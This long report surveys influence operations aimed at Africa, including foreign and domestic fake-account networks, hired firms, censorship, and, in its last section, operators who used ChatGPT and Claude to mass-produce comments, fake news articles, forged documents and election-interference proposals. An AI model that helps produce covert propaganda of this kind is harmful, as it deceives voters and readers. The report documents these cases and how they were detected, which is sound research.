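There is much less public evidence of influence operations by Qatar and Turkey. The Africa Center includes Qatar among the five main foreign sponsors of disinformation in Africa, but its regional accounts do not describe a Qatari campaign. Both countries reach Africans through open media. Qatar funds Al Jazeera, and Turkey's state broadcaster launched TRT Afrika in 2023, with services in Swahili, Hausa, English and French. The large Turkish network that Twitter removed in June 2020 mainly addressed Turks. Turkey and Qatar may prefer to work openly, or investigators may have looked less hard at them.

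### French and Russian trolls in Bangui

On 15 December 2020, less than two weeks before the presidential election in the Central African Republic (CAR), Facebook removed a French network and two Russian ones. Gleicher and Agranovich (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, reported that the French operators had posed as locals, mainly in the CAR and Mali, and that Facebook had found links to "individuals associated with French military". It was the first time Facebook had acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government, according to the Associated Press article *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*.

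*More-Troll Kombat*, by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the clash in detail, based on accounts that Facebook shared with the researchers before removing them. The French operation began in Mali in May 2018, where it praised French and Malian troops and mocked the jihadists they were fighting. A branch for the CAR followed in 2019 and at first posted about French and European aid. The French operators changed focus after Facebook exposed Prigozhin's African pages on 30 October 2019. Within three weeks, they had used a fake account with Muhammad Ali's photograph to open a Facebook group against fake news.

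For most of 2020 the French and Russian accounts posted in the same groups, befriended each other and accused each other of being trolls, which researchers said they did "with complete accuracy and utter hypocrisy". Prigozhin's mining company had paid for a children's cartoon in which a bear from Russia saves a lion from hyenas. The French side replied with a cartoon about a troll farm, in which a drunk manager supervises an employee who does not know which African country she is writing about. Both sides used doctored evidence. At least two French accounts used faces that appear to have come from a generative adversarial network, an earlier kind of AI that can produce realistic photographs of people who do not exist.

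The French operators reached far fewer people in the CAR than the Russians did. Their group against fake news had 34 members, and their most-viewed YouTube video there had 151 views, although they reposted some items as many as 31 times in local groups. The Russians' most popular page there, which celebrated President Touadéra, had 50,000 followers. The Russians had recruited local people and wrote about the coming election, while the French avoided the election and wrote mostly about Russians. Central Africans were presumably more interested in who would govern them than in a quarrel between foreigners. The follower counts may overstate the Russians' reach, since operators can buy followers, but the gap is very wide.

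The researchers also thought the French operation had done harm. A 2018 report from two French government research centres had advised governments to leave the fight against disinformation mainly to civil society, and had warned that covertly manipulating the manipulators would backfire if exposed. People in Bangui who came across a fake fact-checking group had another reason to distrust real ones.

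Nobody has shown who approved the French operation, though it followed French military deployments closely enough to make official involvement plausible. Facebook's wording could describe an officer under orders, a contractor or a group of enthusiastic reservists, and Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory offered no evidence of institutional involvement. Facebook's parent company, Meta, does name governments when it can. In 2023 it traced a network in Georgia to a specific department of the Georgian government.

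### The American network

In November 2022, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described a network with links to people associated with the US military. Only two of the network's 12 target countries, Algeria and Somalia, were in Africa. The operators posed as locals but posted mainly during American business hours, and most of their posts drew little or no response.

*Unheard Voice* (2022), a study by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, had already covered the same accounts, along with related ones on Twitter. It sorted the material into campaigns for Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East, with no separate African group. Africa came up mostly as a warning to audiences elsewhere. The Central Asian accounts mentioned Wagner about 500 times across Twitter and Facebook, and wrote about its killings in the CAR to persuade Kazakhs and Kyrgyz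 that Russia was dangerous. The average tweet got 0.49 likes. The two Twitter accounts with the most followers openly declared a connection to the US military. That is embarrassing for the people who ran the fake accounts, and a modest argument for doing this work openly, as US Africa Command does with its magazine ADF.

### How a hired firm hides its client

Half of the influence operations in Meta's report for early 2023 came from private companies. A government can hire a marketing firm directly or through an intermediary. The firm opens the pages, pays for the advertisements and has its own staff log in. Facebook can trace the devices, payment details and logins to the firm, but it cannot see the contract or bank transfer that would identify the client.

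Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, traced fake accounts in Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, to a seller in Bangladesh that advertises on YouTube and Telegram under the name Salva Store. Such a seller can supply anybody, so finding its accounts in a campaign is weak evidence of who ordered the campaign.

A campaign's content does not reliably reveal the client. In May 2019 Facebook banned Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm whose fake pages had targeted Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia. Before Nigeria's presidential election that February, one of its pages had attacked the opposition candidate, Atiku Abubakar, while another had posed as a page for his supporters. DFRLab suggested that the friendly page might have served to identify those supporters, but a firm working for two clients could also have run both pages. A year later Facebook removed hundreds of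 pages that it linked to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm. Many posed as independent news outlets for French-speaking Africa and covered elections in several countries. Facebook did not name a client in either case.

In 2023 Nimmo and colleagues linked invented news sites and Facebook pages to the Groupe Panafricain pour le Commerce et l'Investissement (GPCI), a small consultancy in Togo. The pages praised Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had seized power in Burkina Faso the previous autumn. Meta judged that GPCI was reviving a network the company had removed in 2021, which had used a charity in the Central African Republic as its front. The man at the centre of that earlier network used the name Harouna Douamba, which the Stanford Internet Observatory (2021) identified as a pseudonym. The Africa Center goes further and says that Russian embassies appear to have helped set GPCI up.

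Traoré's junta, Moscow and Douamba's own business all stood to gain from those pages. More than one of them may have been involved, and Douamba could also have done the work unpaid to attract a customer. Meta's evidence shows which company ran the pages, but not who, if anyone, hired it. It is also unclear who, if anyone, hired LKM Company, the French agency behind the pro-Kinshasa news sites.

In an investigation coordinated by Forbidden Stories and published in February 2023, journalists posed as representatives of a client in an unstable African country who wanted an election delayed. They met an Israeli group that called itself Team Jorge. Its leader, Tal Hanan, showed them software that controlled about 30,000 fake profiles, and appeared to enter the Telegram account of a Kenyan political adviser shortly before Kenya's 2022 election. He said the group had worked on 33 presidential-level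 campaigns, about two-thirds of them in Africa, and had succeeded in 27. After publication he denied any wrongdoing.

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies says that Team Jorge reportedly worked to disrupt over 20 African elections. That number may well come from Hanan's sales pitch, in which he claimed 33 campaigns, two-thirds of them in Africa, and asked for at least €6 million. The recordings of the pitch are good evidence that the service was for sale but poor evidence that it won anyone an election.

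The same investigation exposed Percepto International, another Israeli firm, and linked it to a 2020 campaign against the Red Cross in Burkina Faso. The client was apparently the country's government at the time. The undercover reporters came closer to identifying a government client than Facebook had with Archimedes or UReputation.

### Which sponsor uses which method

Facebook and Meta publish the same basic figures for most networks they remove, so the networks can be compared. The totals below include followers outside Africa, which matters most for the American, Chinese and New Waves networks.

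| Network | Removed | Page followers | Advertising | Whom the company named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group | 2019 | 2.8 million | $812,000 | The firm |
| New Waves and Newave | 2019 | 13.7 million | $167,000 | The two firms |
| UReputation | 2020 | 3.8 million | $331,000 | The firm |
| French network | 2020 | 4,700 | None reported | People associated with the French military |
| Russian network, mainly in the CAR | 2020 | 263,000 | $38,000 | People associated with earlier Prigozhin operations |
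| US network | 2022 | 22,000 | $2,500 | People associated with the US military |
| Chinese network | 2023 | 15,500 | None reported | People associated with an IT company |
| GPCI | 2023 | 65,500 | $500 | The firm |

Networks run by three hired firms or pairs of firms had far more followers than those tied to soldiers. One reason may be that commercial marketers know how to build a page and have a budget for advertisements. Another may be that they buy followers to impress the client. *Unheard Voice* suggests that this may have happened with the American pages, several of which gained thousands of followers in their first weeks and then lost them, possibly because Facebook deleted fake accounts.

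China relies most on open media, because it can offer African outlets things they need, and its fake accounts seem secondary. The Gulf states and Egypt also have open channels, but the campaigns that investigators have caught ran largely through marketing firms and a newspaper. France and the United States already had international broadcasters with real African audiences, and fake accounts run by people close to their militaries added almost nothing to that reach. Russia has combined open media, fake accounts and paid local intermediaries, and has also run its own outlets.

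## Campaigns that African governments run themselves

A government addressing its own citizens already has civil servants, a state broadcaster and the police, whereas foreign sponsors have to find a friendly editor, a radio station or a marketing firm before they can reach Africans. According to Facebook's *June 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), the company removed eight networks that month, the vast majority of which targeted people in their own countries. Three of the eight were African. Facebook linked the Ethiopian network to people associated with a state security agency and the Sudanese one to people associated with a political party. Some of the people behind the Algerian one had worked on the president's 2019 election campaign.

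The Africa Center for Strategic Studies attributes nearly 60% of the 189 documented campaigns in its 2024 count to foreign states, but in East Africa more than 60% were domestic. The continental figure probably understates the domestic share, because foreign researchers have more reason to look for Russian accounts than for a district official's WhatsApp group.

### Ethiopia's war on Twitter

Ethiopian officials were paying for online praise before Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. Global Voices' *Leaked Documents Show That Ethiopia's Ruling Elites Are Hiring Social Media Trolls* (2018) describes a leaked list of at least 13 commentators who had each received at least $300, nearly half of the country's annual GDP per head. At the time, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) held many of the most powerful posts in the ruling coalition. Abiy dissolved the coalition in 2019 and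 formed his own Prosperity Party.

On 4 November 2020, forces loyal to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) attacked federal troops in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The government sent in the army and cut the region's internet and telephone lines the same day. Reporters struggled to get in, so supporters of both sides argued their case to foreign readers on Twitter, in English.

A week into the Tigray war, an account called State of Emergency Fact Check appeared, and the Ethiopian government's spokesperson emailed journalists urging them to follow it. Some of its corrections were sound. It caught the BBC misquoting Abiy, and the BBC apologised. But on 24 November it claimed that TPLF operatives had infiltrated the refugees crossing into Sudan, whose accounts of violence were then reaching the foreign press. *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021), Media Manipulation Casebook's detailed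 study of both sides, found that the account offered no evidence for this. The claim quickly reached a larger audience than anything the account had posted before. The government later claimed that the refugees were young men, and therefore fighters. According to UN figures, 45% were children and 43% were women.

In February 2021 Amnesty International reported that Eritrean soldiers had massacred hundreds of civilians in the Tigrayan city of Axum. The state-affiliated Ethiopian News Agency then interviewed a journalist who claimed that one of Amnesty's witnesses was a Boston man pretending to be a priest, though Amnesty's researchers had never spoken to the man. State television repeated the claim, and government supporters included it in pre-written tweets. The foreign ministry's official account tweeted a blog post about it, then deleted the tweet.

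In Ethiopia, state media and a ministry acted under their own names, but the government's role in its supporters' campaigns is less clear. One of the largest groups organising these supporters, the Global Ethiopia Advocacy Nexus, grew out of a meeting in December 2020 and brought together four diaspora organisations, mostly American. Its members wrote tweets together in WhatsApp groups and on a workplace app, and recruited people with large followings. Pro-government campaigners also ran "click-to-tweet" pages, where visitors could post a prepared message from their own accounts with one click. Ambassadors and official accounts used some of the same hashtags. Neamin Zeleke, who leads the Nexus, says it funds itself and does not work formally with the government.

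Tigrayans had organised in much the same way earlier. Lwam Gidey, an undergraduate in the United States who could not reach her family, launched the site Stand With Tigray with her sister two days after the war began. Within about a week, new pro-Tigray accounts were posting around a quarter of English tweets on the conflict. Hundreds of identical tweets can therefore come from unpaid people with relatives in a war zone, so they are poor evidence of a state operation. Daily Maverick's *How Twitter became a battlefield to shape Ethiopia’s Tigray conflict narrative* (2021) reports a similar finding by DFRLab, that members of the diaspora coordinated most of these campaigns.

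Outright falsehoods were rarer than each side in Ethiopia's Tigray war alleged. Good Authority's *In Ethiopia's digital battle over the Tigray region, facts are casualties* reports that disinformation made up a surprisingly small share of over 500,000 tweets collected from the war's first eleven weeks. Much of the pro-government effort went into persuading foreigners to distrust witnesses.

### A security agency and a "media army"

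Some of Ethiopia's online support came from people much closer to the state. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Ethiopia*, Gleicher (2021) linked a network that Facebook removed in June 2021 to individuals associated with the Information Network Security Agency (INSA), a state intelligence agency that Abiy had helped set up under the old coalition. The network had 62 Facebook accounts and 49 pages, some of which posed as news outlets, and its operators spent only about $7,200 on advertisements. About 1.1 million accounts followed the pages, four times as many as followed the Russian network aimed mainly at the Central African Republic, though Ethiopia has more than 20 times as many people.

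The operators posted mostly in Amharic. They covered Abiy and his party, attacked opposition politicians, and criticised Egypt and Sudan over Ethiopia's dam on the Nile. Gleicher judged that the network was not directly focused on Tigray, but some of the sample posts he published were about it. One mocked the TPLF's leader over a rumour of his death, and another claimed that the "Tigray genocide" was happening only on social media. The attribution was only to people "associated with" INSA, as the earlier one was to people associated with the French military, so it does not establish whether the agency gave the orders.

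Ethiopia's ruling party has its own network for spreading false claims online. Borkena's *Investigative report reveals gov’t “media army” disseminate misleading, false information* (2024) summarises an April 2024 BBC Amharic investigation of WhatsApp and Telegram messages exchanged by staff in seven of Addis Ababa's sub-cities. The investigation found that district leaders and employees had spread false claims about critics on Facebook. Users shared one of these, that a senior churchman had fled the country, at least 898 times in a day. The party denied in writing that any "media army" exists.

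Borkena, a news site hostile to the government, also cites a report by the local outlet Ethio News that the party warned members who failed to like and share the mayor's posts, and that those members lost access to subsidised sugar and other goods. If that is right, the party spends little on its digital army, because it coerces its "volunteers" instead of paying them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia government weaponizing digital tools to silence critics* alleges more broadly that regional party offices must set up such networks down to the level of the *woreda*, or district.

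Schroeder and colleagues interpret this as a change in method. Ethiopia's rulers once relied on censorship, shutdowns and arrests, and now also try to control what people pay attention to by flooding social media with coordinated messages from officials, paid activists and supporters abroad. This account comes mainly from a 2026 working paper by Pohjonen, Kebede and Aalen, and Kebede is also a co-author of Schroeder's. The evidence on Ethiopia's system as a whole therefore comes largely from one small group of researchers, though the BBC's messages and Facebook's removal independently support parts of it.

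### From the Nile dam to the Red Sea

Ethiopia's quarrel with Egypt over the dam drew in operators on both sides. In spring 2021 Facebook removed a small network of accounts that had criticised the dam in Amharic, and linked it to Bee Interactive, an Egyptian marketing firm. The Ethiopian Embassy's *Facebook Shuts Down Accounts Targeting Ethiopia* (2021) publicised that removal two months before Facebook acted against the accounts linked to INSA. On TikTok, Ethiopia's supporters answered Egypt by recalling past victories over foreign powers and talking up Egypt's regional rivals, according to Global Voices' *How social media is fueling geopolitical tensions in the Horn of Africa* (2024).

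Abiy opened the dam in September 2025, and the celebrations became a campaign for access to the sea. Ethiopia has had no coast since Eritrea became independent, and Abiy has said that its people cannot live in a "geographic prison". During the celebrations, the slogan "from GERD to Assab" spread online, pairing the dam's initials with the name of an Eritrean port. *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions* (Tesfaye and Pohjonen, 2025) describes an AI-made video that celebrated the dam and named Assab as the next goal. Birhanu Lenjiso, a former state minister, shared the video.

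Tesfaye and Pohjonen treat such videos as a way for the government to amplify its official line. They show that a former official and popular pro-government accounts spread the material, but not that anyone in office commissioned it. Some of it clearly comes from enthusiasts. The Standard's *AI images intensify Ethiopia-Eritrea war narratives* quotes Eliyas Kebede Zemedkun, who has more than 80,000 Facebook followers and uses free AI tools to make pictures of tanks entering Assab. He said he wanted to promote "Ethiopia's national narrative". Because the prime minister has presented a port as a question of national survival, people like Eliyas will make such material without being paid.

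Their posts circulate while Ethiopia's independent press shrinks. From August 2023 until July 2024, the authorities restricted mobile internet in the Amhara region, where the army was fighting a rebellion, according to Freedom House. In December 2025 they detained Eyob Shimelis, a journalist who publishes on TikTok, after he covered corruption, according to the press freedom group CPJ. In February 2026, with an election due in June, they revoked the licence of Addis Standard, which had nearly a million followers on X, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia revokes media licence of independent outlet Addis Standard* (2026). Three Reuters journalists lost their accreditation the same month, after the agency reported that Ethiopia was hosting a training base for a Sudanese paramilitary force.

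Informal pressure on journalists is less visible to outsiders. Journalists interviewed for CPJ's *Under the shadow of fear* (2026) described warnings, ultimatums from regional officials, and community elders sent to talk them out of stories. One election editor could not find out which areas would vote.

### Uganda's fake accounts and its blackouts

On 8 January 2021, six days before Uganda's presidential election, Facebook removed 220 accounts, 32 pages, 59 groups and 139 Instagram accounts. Facebook's *January 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) linked the network to the Government Citizens Interaction Center (GCIC), part of the information technology ministry. The government's media centre then tweeted that accounts "lost" in the removal belonged to state employees, a kind of evidence that investigators usually lack.

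DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021) identifies five of the account holders as staff of the Government Citizen Interaction Centre (GCIC). Two had used a hashtag that other accounts in the network posted with old riot photographs to make supporters of the opposition candidate, Bobi Wine, look like thugs. One shared a post asking why nobody had shot Wine in the head when he took off his helmet. The tweet from the media centre proves that state employees took part, but not that a superior told them to.

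When an operation acts for a government, Facebook removes everything connected with it, including the real accounts of those responsible. In Uganda it therefore removed the accounts of journalists and editors and the pages of seven news websites, according to DFRLab's *Prominent Ugandan news websites implicated in government-aligned social media campaign* (2021). It also removed what looked like the genuine page of Cecilia Ogwal, an opposition member of parliament who had criticised police brutality. DFRLab called her page an outlier. Two public relations firms in the network promoted President Yoweri Museveni, but DFRLab found no sign that the state employed them.

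Museveni complained that the platforms were not treating people "equitably", and on 12 January the government blocked social media altogether. Facebook was still blocked when the BBC later mapped nearly 200 fake accounts on Facebook and X. One account, which used a photograph of an American health consultant taking a selfie with Museveni, sent a climate activist the message "You will die". Meta suspected people linked to the GCIC but did not share its evidence. The agency denied involvement, and the BBC could not determine whether it was responsible. Few of the posts drew many likes or comments, though a threat can be effective even if only its target sees it.

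Uganda's government cut off the internet before the 2026 presidential election, in which President Museveni won a seventh term. The regulator ordered the blackout in a letter to internet providers, citing the need to stop misinformation and electoral fraud, and officials told reporters that the authorities did not want to "own" the decision, according to the Oman Observer (2026). OONI, a project that measures censorship, dates the shutdown to 13–18 January in *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) and found that WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X were still blocked afterwards.

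An internet shutdown takes a government's trolls offline along with its critics, but the government still has other outlets, as in Uganda, where the state broadcaster stayed on air. The Institute for Security Studies' *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?* suggests that the shutdown may have deepened mistrust instead of preventing disinformation. Reporters could do little to check the election results, and Kigozi (2026), of the digital rights group Unwanted Witness, quotes one as saying they were "reporting blind."

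### Rwanda, Congo and Sudan

Wars produce influence campaigns aimed at neighbouring countries as well as at home. UN experts say that Rwanda supports the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, which Rwanda denies. In 2024 Wack, Linvill and Warren, researchers at Clemson University, identified a coordinated network on X that used posts, some of them written by AI, to praise President Paul Kagame and his party in arguments about the war. The posts are strong evidence that the operators supported Kagame, but weaker evidence that his government employed them. The link to the government was clearer in a 2014 case, when Kagame's own Twitter account posted a reply evidently meant to come from an anonymous account that had been insulting foreign journalists. The presidency said that one of its employees had run the anonymous account without permission.

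Congolese politicians recruited "pressure groups" to turn people against the UN peacekeepers with false stories, including claims that the mission was selling weapons to rebels, according to the Africa Center. In 2022 protesters clashed with troops outside a UN base, and five peacekeepers and more than 30 protesters died. The Africa Center concludes that the stories sparked the violence. They probably contributed, but many people in eastern Congo were already angry at the mission, which had failed for two decades to end the fighting.

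Sudan's army and its rival, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, put out conflicting claims about who holds which town. This can affect which road civilians take when they flee. Before the war, the networks behind the claims manipulated platforms into muting posts by grassroots democracy groups. Both forces were part of the state then, and each now has foreign backers.

There is less public evidence about the Sudanese party network of 2021. Facebook acted on information from Valent Projects, a research agency, but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the network's link to the party. Facebook also did not say whether the account holders had a chance to reply. *Eastern Africa*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, objects to both omissions.

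### The Sahel's military governments

The Africa Center ranks the juntas of Mali and Burkina Faso as West Africa's second-largest sponsors of disinformation, after Russia. The juntas blame France, the UN, the regional bloc ECOWAS and human rights groups for their troubles, and copy Russian techniques. Later, AI-made videos praising Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, spread well beyond the country. Most of the campaigns the Africa Center describes in Niger are Russian. Networks linked to Wagner twice tried to start rumours of a coup before the real one in July 2023. In the month after the coup, posts about Niger on 45 Russian state and Wagner Telegram channels rose by 6,645%.

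Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all suspended foreign broadcasters. Mali took Radio France Internationale (RFI) and the television channel France 24 off the air in March 2022. Burkina Faso suspended RFI that December and France 24 the following March, and Niger's new rulers suspended both in August 2023. These were open, official decisions, so state direction is beyond dispute, but it is much harder to prove that governments directed the anonymous accounts that praised the suspensions.

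In a survey of Malian journalists and media workers that Schroeder and colleagues cite, about 68% either worried about censorship or censored themselves, above all on security and justice. But the government can't control WhatsApp groups as easily as it can expel a French radio station, and Tuareg-led rebels, jihadists, citizen journalists and Malians abroad all publish competing versions of each battle, often before anyone can check them.

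### Kenya's paid hashtags

Kenya's media are freer than the Sahel's, but political disinformation has become a business in Kenya. The Africa Center sees this as a paradox, because manipulators can also take part in an open debate. Five of the nine campaigns it counted in Kenya were domestic.

Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo interviewed paid influencers about how they work for a 2021 Mozilla Foundation report. An organiser, usually anonymous, adds the influencers to a WhatsApp group and gives them a hashtag, material to post and a starting time. They all post at once to get the hashtag onto Twitter's trending list, where people who don't follow them will see it. Influencers earned roughly $10 to $15 for a day's work on three campaigns, and a few had retainers of about $250 a month.

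The influencers often did not know who was paying them. Several campaigns attacked judges and activists who opposed constitutional changes backed by Uhuru Kenyatta, Kenya's president at the time. His allies are the obvious suspects, but the researchers could not trace the money to a client, who could equally have been a wealthy supporter or a state office. At $10 to $15 each, a hundred influencers cost $1,000 to $1,500 a day, about the price of two newspaper articles placed by Russia's Politology network in 2024.

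## Generative AI in the writing and running of campaigns

Text models such as ChatGPT and Claude can now write the kind of posts that people had to write for Kenya's paid influencers. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have described about a dozen campaigns aimed at Africa that used such models. In most of them, the operators used accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies could see their requests. A few cases are less certain because outsiders inferred the use of a model from mistakes in the posts, detection software or writing style.

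### Comments by the batch

Before Rwanda's election of July 2024, some posts from the pro-Kagame network on X revealed that its operators were using ChatGPT, because they included the operators' prompts or the model's replies. One reply, quoted in Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024), offered "50 content ideas" for thanking Kagame's party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. Such posts helped Wack, Linvill and Warren trace at least 464 accounts, which had published about 650,000 posts since January (*Old Despots, New Tricks*, 2024).

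That comes to about 1,400 posts per account, or roughly eight a day, which a person could manage by copying and pasting. ChatGPT added variety. Earlier African networks mostly pasted the same text into many accounts, which made them easier to spot, as Wack explains in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024). This network rarely did. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. Its investigators point out in *Rwandan election content* (2024) that there are only so many ways to make one short point, so a large batch of comments starts to look alike anyway. They also found some tweets that many accounts had posted word for word.

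Although the posts appeared during an election campaign, 52% of the content concerned the conflict in eastern Congo, according to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024). Another 16% targeted Kagame's critics, and the rest praised his record. In May 2024 journalists published an investigation into the death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan reporter. The accounts flooded discussion of the investigation with posts, some of them about the football clubs that Rwanda sponsors.

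It is uncertain whether the government ran the campaign and whether all 650,000 posts used AI, although VOA reports both. Wack calls ChatGPT one of the tools, Africa Confidential refers to actors aligned with the government, and OpenAI links its accounts only to individuals in Rwanda. The accounts posted mainly during working hours and less at weekends, so posting was probably part of somebody's job.

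Two operations in Ghana supported the governing party's candidate, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, before the election of 7 December 2024. One was a network of 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to write X posts praising the party and insulting its rival, according to *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024), a report for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) found that the accounts often posted ten or more times a day, mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Some called the opposition candidate, John Mahama, a drunkard, which he denied.

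A detection tool from Pangram Labs, used by NewsGuard, rated the posts "highly likely" to have been written by ChatGPT. This evidence is good but weaker than in the Rwandan case, because a detector gives only a probability, whereas OpenAI can check its own records. Dimitriadis told Rest of World that all the hashtags and talking points were already popular, so the operators were amplifying an existing argument among Ghanaians.

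OpenAI did have records of the other operation, and its *Covert influence operation* (2025) traces the activity to DigitSol, a commercial firm with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana. DigitSol's website, Empowering Ghana, claimed to represent a youth initiative but gave a contact address in Australia. The operation used ChatGPT to write articles for the site and many of the posts on its social media accounts. It also used ChatGPT to write sets of 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, and a single account would then post all 30 as replies. OpenAI did not name a client. Bawumia was in office, but he was also a party's candidate, and nothing published shows that the Ghanaian state paid for or directed either operation.

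The Kenyan case that Anthropic found in 2026 worked in much the same way. One person used Claude to produce posts in batches of 50 and asked that they sound like ordinary Kenyans commenting on their own initiative. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election and attacked two politicians, Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The operator had chosen the topics, talking points and hashtags beforehand, and often brought drafts for Claude to polish.

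The 2026 operator also used the same method to promote Kenyan retail brands, and so was most likely a hired marketer. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes an earlier network that attacked opponents of a finance bill, praised President William Ruto, and appeared to involve a marketing firm employing influencers. Anthropic thinks the 2026 operator was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement, and as with the paid hashtags of 2021, the client is harder to identify than the person hired.

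### Articles and invented newsrooms

Comments are short and nobody has to approve them, but an article needs a publisher. The operators set up their own publishers, deceived existing ones or already worked for one.

AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that the French agency VIGINUM has linked a set of sites posing as news outlets to African Initiative, a probably state-directed outlet in Moscow. VIGINUM believes that a web marketing company working for African Initiative probably ran the sites. They published several thousand articles, mostly about film, sport and music, apparently so that other media would link to them. Dozens of automated accounts spread the links on blogs, in posts that looked AI-generated and were sometimes translated from Russian. OpenAI separately banned Russian accounts that wrote English and French articles for sites posing as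 African news media. That operation, which OpenAI called "Stop News", also relied on AI-generated images.

The operators behind "No Bell" got articles published in real newspapers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who generated long articles and social media posts about African politics. OpenAI chose the name because one article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, an idea the user admitted was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian from someone they called their manager, including detailed comments on drafts.

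Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI's investigators searched the university's library and a national research database and found no record of him. The photograph on some of his articles also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His name was on 53 articles online, though OpenAI does not say that its model wrote them all. Newspapers including South Africa's *Sunday Independent* published his articles. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that Microsoft's news portal MSN republished some of the material.

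Besides praising Russia, Godsin accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall in several articles of using a South African subsidiary to get round export controls, and in another accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. The user also asked for content about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Editors were presumably more willing to take an expert's column on a subject their readers already argued about.

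The operation also had Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", so the operators had probably bought it from somebody unconnected with them. Meta removed 37 accounts and 29 pages. OpenAI attributes No Bell to people probably based in Russia, but does not name an agency or company. The manager's notes suggest an organisation with a chain of command, and the content suits the Russian government, but several possible employers fit that description.

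LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, automated the whole process. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' stories, in a fixed format that LKM's software could publish without further work. The operation added politics to stories that had none, moved stories from one country to another without their original context, and sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for two audiences. The articles carried invented reporters' bylines. About 70 matching X accounts promoted them, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented.

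The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo make up less than 4% of that total. Anthropic still calls Congo a heavy focus, with some justification. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had Congolese links, and its Congo page was the most popular account in the operation. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic suspects that the operation had one or more customers with a stake in that conflict. LKM is unlikely to have been motivated by its own opinions, because its sites backed different sides in different countries.

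Sputnik Africa was one of several Russian state outlets that published text from four Claude accounts, whose users turned source material into finished copy. The link to a state is about as strong as it could be, because the state owns the publisher. Readers are deceived less than they would be by an invented news outlet, since anyone following Sputnik Africa can find out who owns it. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

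### Running the office

The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui who used Claude to write Radio Lengo Songo's pro-Russian stories also used it to manage the staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the Central African president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote job descriptions, a scoring scheme for articles and a three-strike dismissal procedure. The operators scored their journalists' work against the scheme and asked Claude which of them to keep or fire.

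The operator also drafted statements for spokespeople at the Russian House in Bangui and prepared some texts for the presidency's spokesperson. They kept an updated record of opposition politicians' activities and forged communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry using original design files.

Anthropic concluded that the account holder was Politology's local media coordinator, so the account's link to the Russian state is as strong as the evidence that the SVR controls Politology. Anthropic does not name the coordinator, but All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), written by the investigators whose tip started Anthropic's inquiry, identifies the person as Artur Tevosyan, a Russian translator who grew up partly in France. Tevosyan's subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT for April and May 2026 cost a little over €20 a month each.

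OpenAI told All Eyes on Wagner that the ChatGPT accounts were used mostly to translate and summarise press reviews about the Central African Republic, and for some open-source research. Tevosyan had run a translation business in Paris until the end of 2025, so he could have done all of this himself, but more slowly. Because he used two companies' models, neither company saw all of the work.

In the "Fish Food" case, OpenAI banned a set of accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network of Telegram and X channels. The accounts were mainly used to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some appeared under Rybar's own name. Others were comments that X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar posted word for word, with very different results. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from its users to those accounts.

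The African part of Fish Food consisted of sales documents. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them. The same user asked for help editing a proposal for what looked like an election interference team that would apparently work in Africa. The proposal included local agents and large public events. Other requests concerned an information campaign about Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests.

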